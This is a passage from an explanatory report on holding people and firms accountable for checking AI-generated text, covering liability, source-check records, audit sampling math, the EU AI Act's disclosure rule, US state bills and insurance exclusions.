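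| Random audits | The firm, then whoever fails | A failed audit | The auditor |
| Disclosure labels | The publisher, in lost trust | Releasing AI text without review | Almost nobody outside the publisher |
| Insurance | The insurer, then all policyholders | A claim that the policy covers | The insurer, if it asks for evidence |

Liability depends on someone finding an error, often someone outside the organization. Records and audits can expose a skipped check even when the document is accurate.

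### Signer, supervisor or firm

The signer is the obvious person to hold liable, since the signer ought to know whether anyone opened the sources. But a heavier penalty may change how much a person uses AI more than how well they check it. In a worked example from Huang and colleagues, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a poor checking skill of 0.1 starts checking only after the expected penalty more than doubles, and then catches at most 7 percent of the AI's errors. Once the penalty nearly triples, the worker stops using AI and does the task by hand.

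That outcome suits the firm in the example, but the penalty then works like a ban on AI. A firm that wants AI's speed as well as accuracy needs better checkers or more time to check.

When the person signing the work can't extend a deadline or assign a second reader, a supervisor often can. Courts have begun to fine supervisors for poor oversight. A supervisor can ask who opened the sources and read the answer in a few minutes.

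The firm sets the budget, keeps most of the savings from skipped checks and can usually afford to pay. Whether it can pass responsibility to a supplier is a separate question. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) theorize that firms will hand AI work to outside suppliers when the result is cheap to verify and someone else can take responsibility for it. When either condition fails, they expect the organization to keep the evidence, the review and the sign-off for itself. They illustrate the theory with examples from law, auditing and other fields but do not test it.

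A court filing meets neither condition. It is slow to check, and a lawyer who buys a brief from a freelancer is still fully responsible to the court for it. A newspaper could more easily pay a syndicator to check the names in a summer supplement, but the supplement would still have the newspaper's logo on its cover.

It is probably fairest for the firm to pay by default. The firm could discipline a signer who skipped the check even though it had given them enough time and access to sources. A signer who lies about the check should answer for that personally.

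### Time for a named reviewer

Naming one reviewer does little good unless that person has time to check the work. At ten minutes a citation, a document with 30 citations takes five hours. A reviewer with 25 free hours a week can check five such documents, and a sixth has to wait or go to another reviewer.

Managers may dislike that limit, but it forces whoever orders more output to find more time for checking it. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a release. Reporters asked to approve AI versions of their own stories may not have that power.

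A manager who sees five booked hours still can't tell whether the reviewer spent them reading sources or correcting commas.

### Records that someone opened each source

A useful record gives the source for each claim, the page and sentence that support it, the checker's name and the date. If writing that down takes two minutes per citation, a document with 30 citations needs an extra hour. A database log takes less work, but it proves only that somebody opened a case.

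An AI system can also fill in such a list, including the supporting sentences, so someone other than the checker has to open a few of the sources and compare them with the list.

The record should also include what staff asked the AI system to do. Hydari and Muzaffar call it "rule debt" when an organization's rules move into the prompts people give AI systems, where the rules have no owner, version history or tests. Deloitte's instruction to an AI tool to complete citations fits this description, since it effectively set a rule for handling sources.

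Some firms will resist keeping records of their checks because a gap in them could help an opponent in a lawsuit. Courts and clients could remove the advantage of keeping no records by treating a missing record as a sign that nobody checked.

### How many citations to check

Suppose a document has n citations, f of them are false, and a checker looks up k at random. The chance of finding at least one false citation is

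1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 30 citations, 3 of them false, the chance that five random checks all miss is 27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26, or about 0.57. The checker therefore finds something with a probability of 0.43. Ten checks raise this to 0.72. If only one citation is false, the formula reduces to k/30.

| Citations checked, out of 30 | 1 false | 3 false | 10 false |
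|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 43% | 89% |
| 10 | 33% | 72% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance | 29 | 19 | 7 |

A partial check can also find one false citation and miss others. Ten checks of a document with three false citations find one on average, so finding any should lead to a check of every citation. Even with that rule, the document goes out with all three errors 28 percent of the time, because the ten checks find none of them.

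A firm learns more about its process by sampling across many documents. If it checks five citations in each of 20 briefs, and 1 percent of all its citations are false, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false citation. If 10 percent are false, it is almost certain to find one. But finding none in those 100 checks doesn't prove much. If 3 percent were false, the checks would still find none about one time in twenty, and about 60 percent of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one.

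Sampling works better on the records of checking than on the citations, because a sample can easily miss one false citation, but someone who skips the work usually leaves many bad records. Suppose a lawyer opened only half of a brief's 30 sources and made up the records for the rest. An auditor who tested five records at random would catch at least one made-up record 98 percent of the time, even if every citation in the brief was correct.

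Requiring a record of each check also means a smaller penalty can deter skipping. Skipping the check on a 30-citation brief saves five hours, worth $1,500 at $300 an hour. If the firm audits one brief in twenty and always notices a missing record, the penalty must exceed $30,000 for skipping to cost more than it saves on average. If the auditor instead ignored the records and looked up five citations, they would find a single false one only a sixth of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed $180,000. Lawyers whose unchecked briefs happened to be accurate would never be penalized under that kind of audit.

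Few firms could impose even a $30,000 penalty on an employee. They don't need to if they refuse to file anything without a complete record, because a missing record then always delays the lawyer's filing. The audits only have to deter people from inventing records. If a firm files 400 briefs a year and audits one in twenty, testing five records in each audited brief takes about eight hours a year at five minutes a record.

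Reviewing a sample is enough to test whether people are doing their checks, or to reject a document full of errors, such as the summer reading list. It also suits work in which an occasional mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. Every item needs checking when a single error matters, as in court filings, quotations, and claims about health, the law or named people.

### What Europe requires publishers to disclose

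Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, organizations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. A separate exception covers some law enforcement uses.

The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Makers of existing AI systems have until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but publishers have no extra time to label text.

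Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the rule, published on July 20, public interest covers politics, health, consumer safety and much else. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. McClatchy's repackaged stories would often count as public interest if the company published them in Europe, but a fashion article on one of Ventures Media's Belgian sites probably wouldn't.

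Much of the work that has caused trouble elsewhere falls outside the rule. The Commission excludes a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations, and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Politico's Report Builder wrote reports for one subscriber at a time, so a similar European product might also be exempt. Court briefs seem to be exempt too, since their purpose is to persuade a judge.

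### Review in name only

A publisher can avoid the label by reviewing the text, so the exception encourages checking if the review is real. The Commission requires reviewers to know the subject and examine the substance, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval and simply having an editorial policy don't count. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the review.

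These guidelines are not binding, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out, and the publisher decides for itself whether its review was good enough. Suppose a site posts 100 AI-written articles a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 50 hours of staff time. Just clicking "approve" on each would take under two hours, and the articles would still appear without a label, so a publisher that cared only about cost would do that.

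Readers can't tell whether an unlabeled article was written by a person, written by AI and checked by someone, or written by AI and approved without checking. Anyone affected can complain to the national authorities, but they would have to suspect both that AI wrote the text and that nobody examined it. The publisher must disclose who holds editorial responsibility, but it can name the company itself, so readers may never learn who did the review.

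The fines are large enough to matter if an authority investigates. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a publisher with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000.

Under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June, signatories must document how they meet the disclosure rules and have a process for checking that their labels are correct, in proportion to their size, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories also commit to having policies for human review, but that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. At many newspapers, those procedures leave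 reporters to check their own quotations. According to a list kept by the European Commission (2026), 219 organizations had signed the part on labeling by November 18, including the news sites Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia.gr.

Authorities could close most of the gap by asking for records. A publisher that relies on the exception could keep, for each article, the reviewer's name and the source that supports each factual claim. An authority could then check 20 articles picked at random. If half of the 20 had no real record, checking just five of them would turn up at least one such article 98 percent of the time.

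### Reader distrust of labels

Publishers have a reason to avoid labeling text as AI-generated, because readers tend to trust labeled text less. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. This was partly because readers assumed that AI had written the entire headline.

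Readers' distrust of text labeled as AI-written is deserved if nobody checked it. But a publisher that labels AI text it has checked carefully can unfairly lose readers to a rival that labels nothing. A more specific label, such as "AI wrote this summary, and an editor compared it with the original article", would be fairer to that publisher. The European code encourages companies to add such detail. But a false claim of checking would mislead readers more than no label does, so this wording also needs records to support it.

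### Bills in New York and California

New York's legislature has passed the FAIR News Act, by 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly. The bill would require a conspicuous notice on news that generative AI substantially created, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it as of early December 2026.

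An article needs no notice if it is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects human authorship, so an editor who rewrote every sentence of an AI draft for style could probably avoid the notice without checking any sources. The European exception at least refers to review.

The first version of the bill, from August 2025, had sections on the oversight of AI systems and on workplace protections. The amended text, on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, has no separate section on either, but has sections on transparency requirements and enforcement. The bill might have regulated how newsrooms check AI output, but it became mainly a labeling bill.

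Unions support the bill, but it raises questions under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to tell publishers what to print. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, a commentary from a think tank that favors limited government, calls the mandate unworkable and predicts that it would hurt the smallest outlets most. Hochul showed some sympathy for constitutional objections in November, when she vetoed a different bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected that it would also cover artistic work, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. That objection is weaker against a bill limited to news, though news also has strong constitutional protection.

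California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of laws in September 2026 that bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), which drew on information from the governor's office. If that summary is accurate, the ban will be as hard to enforce as newsroom bans on AI-written text.

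### What insurers will cover

Liability gives a firm less reason to check AI output when an insurer pays the claim. Law firms and consultancies buy professional liability insurance against mistakes in their work, though lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from liability policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims that arise from almost any use of AI, including AI-generated text. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Because insurers choose whether to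 use these clauses, a firm has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

A broad insurance exclusion for AI-assisted work makes the firm bear the whole loss, which should encourage checking. But it treats a firm that opened every source the same as one that opened none, and if the firm can't pay, the injured person gets nothing. An insurer could do better by covering AI-assisted work on condition that the firm keeps source records, or by charging less to firms that let it audit those records. The insurer would then have a financial reason to look for skipped checks before they caused harm.

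Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have also offered cover, through the company Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This may help a business whose chatbot deteriorates, but it is a poor fit for invented citations, because AI tools are known to produce them even when working normally.

### Costs for small firms

Lawyers working alone have no colleague to name as reviewer, and a small newspaper may have two reporters.

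However, the time needed for checking depends largely on the number of claims, not the size of the firm. A lawyer working alone who cites 12 cases needs two hours to check them and can save time by citing eight. Two such lawyers could each test five of the other's source records in less than half an hour before filing, as long as they protect client confidentiality. Small publishers can rely on a supplier that agrees in writing to check names, titles and quotations, and look up a few themselves.

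Formal audits and legal advice cost small firms more in proportion to their income, so it makes sense to require the records from everyone but the audit program only from larger firms. If a firm can't afford to check a document, it can write a shorter one that costs less to check.

### Blaming the reviewer

Naming a reviewer can give management someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, which include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, blaming the nearest human operators protected the technology's reputation.

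A reporter who must approve five AI versions of a story by the end of the day could be blamed for the AI's mistakes without having chosen the tool, the number of versions or the deadline. The McClatchy contract protects journalists from being disciplined for a chatbot's mistakes, but it leaves nobody to hold responsible unless the company accepts the responsibility itself.

The objection is weaker against people who controlled the step that failed. A lawyer who chose to use ChatGPT and filed its output without checking an available database was not a victim of the system's design. A fair test is whether the reviewer had the sources, enough time and the power to refuse release without being punished. If any of these was missing, the person who withheld it should be held responsible for the error. Records of booked hours and refused releases would protect reviewers by showing what management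 knew.

### Output that nobody needs to check

Some AI output isn't worth checking. Suppose 2 percent of a company's AI summaries contain an error that does $50 of harm on average. A ten-minute check by someone paid $30 an hour costs $5 and prevents, on average, at most $1 of harm. Internal meeting notes, rough translations and first drafts that someone will rewrite often fall into this category.

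The publisher's estimate of harm is the weak point, because other people bear the harm. A list of closing restaurants looks trivial to the newspaper, but not to the Boise brewery that appeared on one by mistake. If one summary in a thousand did $10,000 of harm to somebody, the expected harm would be $10 per summary, and the $5 check would prevent more harm than it cost if it caught more than half of those errors.

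A publisher could leave text unchecked if the text names no person or business, gives no advice on health, money or law, and is easy to correct. It should label that text as unchecked and check a random sample to test its estimate of 2 percent.
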